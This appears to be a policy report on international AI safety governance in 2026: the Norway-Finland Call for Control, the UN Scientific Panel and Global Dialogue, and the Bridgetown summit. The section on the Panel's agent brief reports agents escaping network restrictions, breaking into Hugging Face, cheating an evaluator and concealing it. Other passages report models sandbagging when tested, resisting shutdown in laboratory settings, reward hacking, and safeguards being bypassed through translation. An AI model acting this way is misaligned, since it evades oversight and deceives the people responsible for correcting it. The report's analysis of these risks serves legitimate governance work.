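Norway and Finland hosted a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October, in which 22 countries and the Commission took part. According to AsiaOne, they discussed cooperation on managing risks, ways to build trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that what is known about the safety of these models comes from their developers, and proposed a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents.

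Wong also suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions each lead on one subject and develop practical tools, using existing efforts where possible. This would let willing governments start at once, but it would postpone the harder questions. Wong said he wanted to try the pilot before anyone considered a wider framework. AsiaOne's report describes proposals but no joint decision.

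Norway has since pursued the subject in other forums. Teraz.sk reported on 2 November that Norway had asked the EU to focus on concrete results on AI. On 6 November, at a ministerial meeting in Copenhagen, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that frontier AI safety would be the top priority when Norway chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The ministry said Norway would use the year to follow up on the call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

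The chairmanship gives Norway a year of regular meetings with governments that mostly agree with it. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries were on the launch list, all except Sweden and Lithuania. The group could share evaluators or agree on a common form for incident reports, but it has no authority to start negotiations at the UN.

On 12 November Micaelsen signed a statement with Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they "committed to explore collaboration" in six areas, the first two being computing infrastructure and defence. The third, which is closest to the call, is for Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body, to share good practice on testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The fourth is dialogue on making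 international AI governance more compatible, including ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to support each other.

The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, depends on available resources and does not mention the Call for Control. Norway could still learn a lot from it, because the British institute has years of experience testing frontier models. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported in October that Norway's government is also working on a national strategy for AI safety.

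### Which request has moved

The request to governments has made the most progress, mainly on incident reports. Singapore has proposed a way to share them, and on 9 November Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in Paris in a pledge to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). There has been much less progress on access to expertise. The British-Norwegian exchange provides it, but only between two rich neighbours, while the call promised such access to all regions.

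There has been a little progress on the request to companies. Companies took part in the Paris pledge, which also covers testing the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, but a pledge is still some way from mandatory testing. The pledge's text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

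There has been little progress toward the proposed institution. Reports of the autumn meetings mention no draft resolution, conference or expert group to explore it. On 1 December EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, a summary of a Politico report. Their call adds to the political support for an agreement but, like earlier appeals, does not open negotiations.

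The call arguably made this likely, since it sets no deadline and names no forum where states should negotiate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded to the leaders' speeches and appeals that week in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

On launch day, NRK asked Micaelsen what a call changes. He did not point to any direct effect. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that he said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because the most advanced research is in the hands of a few companies in a few countries. Støre gave the Wall Street Journal a similar explanation, saying that some leaders have to step forward and take responsibility, and that the American president talks as if only beating China matters.

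These answers explain why Norway acted, but not why the call has no timetable. A better defence is that negotiating a deadline and a named forum would have taken weeks, and Støre could hardly have secured Canada's agreement in ten minutes. But leaving them out lets any of the roughly 30 signatory governments do nothing for a year without breaking a commitment.

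## What do the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue do?

The Call for Control asks UN members to build on what already exists before considering a new institution. The General Assembly had created two bodies in August 2025 that members could build on. The Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, reviews the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year. Neither can inspect a developer, set a standard or draft a treaty. But the Panel gives countries without frontier AI companies a scientific assessment that no government edits, and the Dialogue lets them take part in discussions about how to govern AI.

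### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Both ideas came from the UN advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. It had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and it published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. According to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), the members did not want to leave AI "to the whims of markets alone". Their first proposal was a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They also proposed a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help countries build capacity, and a framework for data.

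Member states were by then finishing the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and had already put the panel in their draft. They adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact committed them to a panel and a dialogue but left the membership, powers and timetable to be decided later.

Spain and Costa Rica led months of talks on those details (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Spain's Foreign Ministry presented the consensus as a sign of broad international support (*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025), but the consensus lasted less than six months.

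### What the negotiators cut back

The clearest change concerns military AI. In the second revision of the UN's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described the scope of the Compact, an earlier agreement. In the third, dated 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the draft also confined the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, including what the scientists may study, to the non-military domain, and this wording went into the final text.

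The Panel accepts that this limit covers more than weapons systems. It treats chemical and biological risks as outside its mandate where they concern the military. It can therefore assess whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army make one.

The Assembly also did less than the advisory body had asked for. The advisory body wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but the resolution provides for one meeting of at most two days. The resolution omits the standards exchange and the data framework. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget, so the process depends on donations and existing staff.

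### How the Panel works

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the scientific panel, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments may nominate candidates. The list has to balance regions and genders, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees.

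The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other 34 members come from 34 different countries, including Finland, Singapore and Canada but not Norway or Barbados. So under the definition used here, 36 of the 40 members come from outside the two AI superpowers, while the companies they study are distributed very differently.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which thinks the UN should not govern AI, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's main allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The vote showed that the United States could not stop the Assembly from setting up a body it disliked. The vote is weaker evidence that governments support controls on frontier AI, because they give up very little by approving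 a list of scientists.

The members elect a pair of co-chairs, of whom one must come from the developed world and the other from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The members can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and present an annual report at the Global Dialogue.

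The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. The Panel may describe the evidence and the options but may not tell governments which to choose. According to a UN press release, Guterres contrasted the Panel at its first meeting with the advisory body, whose work had been "policy-oriented".

The panel's conflict-of-interest rules rely on disclosure. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not exclude employees of AI companies, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The resolution also does not set out when a member should step aside from a discussion. It requires donations to be made public, but not the declarations. As UN experts on mission, members also promise not to take instructions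 from a government or anyone else.

The Panel's bigger weakness on frontier AI is its limited access to information. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to demand a model, a document or an interview. It can only work with what developers disclose and what outside researchers find out. Guterres said in February that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", as reported in AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), but the Panel can do little about that directly because it only reviews other people's research.

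### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, over one three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, gave money or in-kind support. Guterres called the report a "downpayment" in remarks published by the UN (2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the panel's press release of 1 July (2026).

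Much of the report is about health, education, jobs, languages and children. Its most useful finding on frontier AI for middle powers is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. Norway and Finland's request for access to "trusted evaluation" in all regions addresses this problem.

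The tests are also becoming less reliable. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform badly on tests for dangerous abilities. In laboratory settings, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Meanwhile, one study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

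The report also gives figures on how concentrated AI is. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. "Notable" is a much wider category than "frontier", so frontier development is probably concentrated in even fewer countries than these figures suggest.

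The Panel was less certain about several matters a treaty would have to address. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to corporate codes, and found little evidence of how well they work. A government could cite the report to show that frontier models need better oversight, but would find much less in it about which kind to choose.

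Governments that wait for settled science may miss their chance to intervene, a problem the Panel calls the "evidence dilemma". This is a reason to act early, but it is not by itself a reason to adopt any particular measure, and somebody who fears bad regulation more than AI accidents could accept it and still prefer to wait.

The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The Panel's report nevertheless contains some mild recommendations. In a passage on manipulation by chatbots, the Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Elsewhere it calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between frontier developers, governments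 and scientists.

The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not identify the disputed points or the members who disagreed, so a diplomat cannot tell whether 40 members or 25 supported a particular sentence. This is a gap because the panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement.

### The brief on AI agents

The resolution also allows thematic briefs between annual reports. In July the Panel was planning briefs on the environment and child safety, among other subjects, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it wrote its first brief about the breach. The Panel released an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, ten weeks after the breach ended and on the same day as the Call for Control.

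The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises the brief and describes a series of events that extends beyond the July break-in. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

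The Panel explains why an agent might behave like this by looking at how developers train it. Developers reward an agent for high scores on tasks. The agent may find a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted (reward hacking), or it may interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). If training rewards such behaviour, the agent can learn to pursue the score at the expense of the task. A more capable agent will be better at finding loopholes and concealing them.

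In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes Bengio as saying that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system. The Panel says that people stopped these agents, but that this does not show they could stop more capable ones. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is.

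The brief gave middle powers a scientific reason to share incident reports, since no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The Panel also helped them by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, two days before France made a similar case in the Security Council. The brief made no recommendations but reviewed practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt. Panel member Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, warned that these practices may not be enough for more autonomous agents.

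Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who are outside the Panel, argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the breach was mainly a company's failure of oversight, and that the brief makes it look like a technical mystery. They think this draws attention away from corporate liability, which legislators already know how to use. They also object to the choice of case and to the Panel's "structural opacity".

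In its press release, the Scientific Panel partly answers the main objection. It accepts that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but considers goals acquired in training the more serious concern. Both explanations can be correct, because a company can be at fault for an insecure test environment even if nobody fully understands why its agents tried to leave it. The remedies differ, however, because a country's courts can hold companies within their jurisdiction liable, while finding out whether a training method produces deceptive agents requires access to the developer's models and records. The complaint about opacity is harder to dismiss, because the declarations are unpublished and the disagreements unidentified.

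### "Apocalyptic" language

AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that a journalist at the launch asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people developing AI thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Barral replied that scientists should invest in understanding and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said the debate had swung between killer robots and indifference, and that the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

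The three Panel members were criticising how other people talk about AI, and AFP reports no disagreement between them, though they differ in emphasis. In July Bengio had said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa had described the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" as too high. Barral's employer builds frontier models and has an interest in calmer language, but her point about evidence is close to Bengio's.

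### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

Journalists and officials often compare the Panel with the IPCC, which the advisory body took as its model, but the two treat governments very differently. Bengio chairs an older scientific review of AI, the International AI Safety Report.

| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members, the same people for three years | Hundreds of scientists, with new teams for each assessment | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
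| Role of governments | The Assembly appoints the members but does not approve the text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Governments nominate advisers; the experts decide the content |
| Speed | First report about three months after the first meeting; first brief ten weeks after the breach | Five to seven years for a full assessment cycle | Roughly one edition a year |
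| Subject | Civilian AI in general | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which slows its work and lets reluctant governments weaken the wording. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily claim later that the science is foreign or biased. The Panel's findings lack this backing because governments do not approve them. The United States, for example, voted against appointing the Panel's members and never had to accept their findings.

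The faster method is probably still the right one for frontier AI. A report that took six years would describe models no longer in use, and the United States or China could delay the text indefinitely. Governments that want an agreement could ask the Assembly to endorse particular findings separately, which would put states on record without slowing the Panel.

The Safety Report is a closer match. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. The UK government published an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl,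 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The Safety Report has more specialists in frontier safety than the UN Panel and a longer record on the subject. The UN Panel's advantage is political, since every UN member could vote on its membership and every government receives its report. This matters most to the many countries that had no adviser on the Safety Report. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the two reports had helped governments converge on a shared list of risks. Bengio leads both, so some of that convergence is unsurprising, and agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

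### How the Global Dialogue works

The Dialogue meets once a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The programme includes a session for senior government representatives, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, open-source software and human rights.

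Camelli and de Mooij call this a "non-negotiating format", in which participants exchange views but do not draft a treaty. In January 2026 they proposed using the first two sessions to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with annexes that governments could negotiate. The first annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. Norway funded their paper eight months before launching the Call for Control.

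### The Geneva session

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first full session on 6 and 7 July 2026. At a press conference recorded in the UN's *Media stakeout* (2026), Tammsaar reported more than 4,000 participants, 24 side events and more than 1,500 written submissions. All 193 member states could take part, and López said many had been eager "to finally have a say" in AI governance.

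The four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI; the AI divide between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. The two days therefore had to cover frontier safety along with most other aspects of civilian AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

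Guterres made the most specific appeal on frontier AI in the opening session. According to *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript from the UN, he asked for common baselines and verification methods, a request he would repeat in the Security Council in November. He said that without them, a patchwork of incompatible rules would raise costs and protect no one. He did not say what the baselines should contain or who should check them. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, acknowledging that the Dialogue is about civilian AI but saying that AI "does not respect that line." He proposed a pledge on child safety and announced plans for a global AI fund.

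The United States had stayed away from the launch meeting in September 2025 but sent a delegation to Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe its participation as working-level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that governance should start from independent and credible science, and warned against a race to the bottom. Even with this modest American presence, the Dialogue is one of the few places where the United States still discusses AI governance with every other government.

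The session closed on 7 July, two days before the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face, which dominated discussion that autumn. The Panel had already warned about agents breaking their instructions, but delegates had only a forecast and some laboratory results to discuss. By September, they could have discussed an actual incident, with a victim and a record of the agents' actions.

Delegations did not have to agree to anything in Geneva. The formal outcome is the co-chairs' summary, which Tammsaar said they would write later. A summary can record that many speakers wanted common tests for frontier models, but it creates no commitment, and governments can say they never approved a passage they dislike. Tammsaar had told delegates that the aim was to understand their differences better and find common ground, not to eliminate them.

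Several participants in the Brookings discussion later that month saw the UN meeting as a qualified success, and more than one thought it was the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would come next. One participant suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

### New York in 2027 and the future of both mandates

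The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. It could produce more than the first, because Resolution 79/325 instructs the next co-chairs to hold consultations between governments and "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is the only point in the process at which the resolution requires governments to look for an agreed position. The results of the consultations will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

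The UN General Assembly resolution schedules the review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so governments should have at least three months between the New York session and the review. Tanner and colleagues write instead that the two will coincide. At the review, the Assembly may decide whether and how both bodies continue. The Panel members' terms run into early 2029, but the Dialogue is less secure. The resolution describes it as annual but fixes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, and some participants in the Brookings discussion took this to mean that it has a mandate for just one more meeting.

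The Assembly does not appear to have changed either mandate in its current session, the 81st. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) described both bodies on 11 November in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, without mentioning any revision. They were more concerned about who will succeed Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. The next Secretary-General will inherit the child safety pledge, the proposed fund and the other initiatives announced in Geneva, and could let any of them lapse.

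The consultations before the New York session are the earliest scheduled opportunity for the countries behind the Call for Control to get other governments to discuss an international institution. The resolution does not define how governments are to "agree". If the co-chairs follow the usual UN preference for consensus, the United States could keep any mention of such an institution out of the text. If they accept the view of a large majority instead, the countries behind the Call could take a stronger text to the 2027 review, where no state has a veto.

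## Why do small and developing states tie safety to access?

The countries behind the Call for Control cannot win a majority in the General Assembly without developing states. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, includes 134 of the UN's 193 members. Before the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building above safety, but many small and developing states say they cannot have one without the other. If a safety agreement gave them no computing power, skills or local data, they would still have to take other people's word that a model is safe.

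### The argument

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, spoke on 23 November 2026 at an AI safety summit that her government hosted with the UN in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she said that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

Part of the problem is that AI models may go untested in the languages small states use. Guterres told the summit about a new Scientific Panel brief on the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. According to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026), models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so an American developer has little commercial reason to check how its safeguards work in Bajan, the local creole, and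 probably nobody will check unless Barbados does.

Poor countries also lack people who can respond when something goes wrong. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The World Bank counts about 25 low-income countries, so most of them have no team. Small islands and the poorest countries use the same argument, but Barbados, which the Bank classes as high-income, mainly lacks scale, while the poorest countries also lack money.

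Small states also tie safety to access because they depend on services that others control. In September Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamas' innovation minister, asked whether small states could get new technology, adapt it to local conditions and rely on it "when our people need it most". The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that he was thinking of hurricanes. If an island plans its evacuations with a foreign forecasting model, it has a safety problem when the supplier withdraws the model, even if it works perfectly.

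Small states often rely on foreign regulators, but this is harder to do for frontier AI than for medicines. Caribbean countries, for example, have a shared system that speeds up the approval of medicines by relying on larger regulators' reviews. This works because a public authority somewhere has tested the medicine, and the medicine acts in much the same way in the Caribbean as in Europe. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. The Scientific Panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and the tests may not carry over to another language. The case for access is therefore strong for testing and emergency response, but weaker for every country building its own models.

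### Does wider access spread dangerous capabilities?

The main argument against wider access is that more people will misuse powerful AI if more people can run it. A company can close the account of a customer who tries to design a weapon, but it cannot recall a model the customer has downloaded, and a skilled user can train the model to ignore its safeguards. A new computing centre with few security staff would also be easier to steal from. This worry has a nuclear precedent. The plutonium in India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

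How much this matters depends on what a country receives.

| What a country receives | How it protects people | What it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in local languages | Shows where a model's safeguards fail | Very little, if testers do not publish working attacks |
| Trained evaluators and incident teams | Lets a government check claims and respond to a breach | Some, because attackers can use the same skills |
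| Time on shared processors | Lets researchers run tests and local services | Little at the frontier, more if nobody checks the users |
| Use of a frontier model through its developer's service | Brings benefits in health or forecasting | Some misuse, which the developer can monitor and cut off |
| A frontier model to download | Ends dependence on the supplier | The most, because nobody can recall it |

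Most of what small states ask for is in the first three rows. The counter-argument is mainly about the last.

Supporters of access can also reply that attackers do not need a regional computing centre, because they can already rent processors abroad and download models somewhat less capable than the best. Keeping processors out of Barbados would mostly hold back researchers and officials who would have followed the rules.

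Testing in local languages also helps people elsewhere. If a model's safeguards are weak in Swahili, for example, anyone in the world can get around them by translating a harmful request into Swahili.

These replies are incomplete because some supporters of access want much more than tests and shared processors. French president Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models and be able to scrutinise the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Scrutiny would make compliance with an agreement easier to check, but if several regions built models near the frontier, there would be more developers to supervise.

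According to allAfrica, Microsoft president Brad Smith told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI was in some respects advancing faster than safety work, but he also wanted AI to spread faster, particularly in the global South. The two positions are compatible if safety work speeds up too. Microsoft sells the cloud services on which much of that AI would run.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, more than 250 people attended, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. In its preview, the UN listed ministers from Norway and Finland, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts among those expected. The UN also said that the discussions would exclude military AI and that one roundtable would cover access, inclusion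 and linguistic diversity.

Mottley was a natural host because since 2022 she has led the Bridgetown Initiative, a campaign to change how international lenders treat countries exposed to climate disasters. Her complaint about AI is similar, since small islands did little to cause climate change or the risks of AI and have little say in the response to either. According to allAfrica, she told the summit that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that apply to them.

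Guterres supported this by saying that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is hard to believe literally, because the whole General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. He probably meant smaller forums such as the G7, the OECD and the AI summits, which leave out most developing countries.

### What Mottley asked for

Mottley made her most specific demands in a conversation with Guterres. According to allAfrica, she said yes to two questions. One was whether a frontier lab should have to pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. The other was whether Barbados should be able to shut out the lab's models in an emergency, using a "kill switch". She said the buyer's ability to say "No more" had to be "a condition of the sale".

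The two demands, a kill switch and liability, deal with different accidents. A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought began to misbehave inside, say, its tax office. It would not stop the imagined attack on the bank, because Barbados would not have bought the agent that broke in from abroad. Hugging Face was not using the agents that entered its systems in July either. Liability is more useful in such cases because the victim needs no contract with the AI company. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but if the company had no assets on the island, the bank would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

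A country also needs bargaining power to set conditions on sales. A company that dislikes Barbados's terms can stop selling there and lose little revenue. Macron said that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, France's November declaration on AI safety, to get access to markets. The EU could credibly threaten to deny access, but Barbados would need to act with other countries that asked for the same terms.

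### The Call to Action

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. The call has no legal force, and governments did not have to accept it line by line because the UN had not planned a negotiated outcome.

Xinhua reports that participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing and responding to AI risks, particularly in the global South. Their most concrete idea was to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up the pools together.

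Pooling computing power and engineers makes sense for small countries. An island might need a large cluster for two weeks to test a model before its health service starts using it, then hardly need it for the next two months. Fifteen governments could keep the same machines busy and share the engineers. Caribbean countries already share a university and an examinations board. Bastian proposed something similar in September, with Caribbean countries pooling expertise and resources while each kept control of critical decisions.

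Members of a regional computing pool would have to agree on who hosts the machines, who gets time on them in an emergency and who checks what users are doing. The pool would make them less dependent on foreign AI services, but they would still need American hardware, because American companies design most of the chips and the US government controls their export.

Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This sounds very much like the Call for Control, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, according to Gill. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the call. Norway and Finland had asked for control and included access among their requests, while Barbados started from access and ended up supporting control. This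 suggests that the two groups could back the same text in the Assembly.

### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). He had asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September, but the deadline, which falls in late November 2027, was new.

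Guterres told reporters that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also include support so that every country could put these into practice, which is also the argument for access. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that he wanted comparable evaluations and common terminology but accepted that national approaches would differ.

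It is unclear how strong this framework would be. Three days before the summit, Gill described it as "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That is hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models, because a government can adopt a common testing method by itself, but Barbados cannot oversee a model in San Francisco unless the developer or the American government allows access. Guterres's wording also varied. He also described a joint call from Bridgetown for states to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do within a year without completing one.

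Guterres will not be there to press them, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. As of 23 November, the UN had not yet selected his successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States, which rejects global control of AI, can veto any candidate it thinks would push the subject too hard. Guterres said he would advise his successor, who is free to ignore the advice, that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

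The governments have to do the work. One of them, perhaps Barbados or Norway, could introduce an Assembly resolution that starts a drafting process and names someone to lead it. Without such a resolution, the main opportunity is the Global Dialogue's New York session on 3 and 4 May 2027, the only one before the deadline. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the months before that session will decide whether broad participation produces common understanding. It also points out that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy makes agreement harder. The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, which would leave about two months to finish a text. That is enough time to agree on a short list of shared tests and definitions, but probably not on a new oversight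 body.

### The Global Fund

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres took up an idea from the UN's advisory body and proposed a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion. He told the summit the money would build basic capacity in developing countries, meaning skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems".

UN News (2026) reported that he called the sum less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. This is true of the largest companies, such as Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, which each take in more than $300 billion a year. But $3 billion is also a small sum for the countries that would receive it. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77, it comes to about $22 million each. That would pay for a good team of evaluators for several years, but a single large AI data centre can cost more than the whole fund.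 The fund's limited size is a further reason to share processors, and it weakens the fear that the fund would create new frontier developers.

Progress has been slow. In July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In November EconoTimes and allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal, and neither named a contributor. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That equals a third of the UN's target, but the pledge is not a contribution to the fund. Developing countries have reason to be wary of such targets, because rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that goal two years late.

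A cheaper scheme, a UN-backed network of centres for AI capacity-building, is already running. Institutions from several regions launched it on 5 July, the day before the Geneva session began. Fudan University, whose centre represents China in the network, says members will develop courses and widen access to open computing and data. According to Guterres, the network had 27 centres in five regions by November. Members can share the resources they already have, but a country with no processors still needs someone to buy them.

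### Kenya and South Africa

Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries on the Call for Control's launch list, so they are on record as wanting both testing and access.

Kenya has pursued both aims elsewhere, by helping to found the network of AI safety institutes and by drafting strict duties for AI providers. Its national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, concentrates on infrastructure, data and research, and a Kenyan institution signed the capacity-building network's framework in Geneva. Kenya is therefore a useful test of the argument for access. If its officials could evaluate a model in Swahili and act on the result under Kenyan law, other African governments could copy their approach.

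South Africa has approached AI mostly as a development issue. During its 2025 G20 presidency, it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. Fudan University's list of those who signed the network's framework in Geneva includes the African Union, to which South Africa belongs, but not South Africa itself. The country has 12 official languages, including a sign language, so tests done only in English would miss much of how its people use AI.

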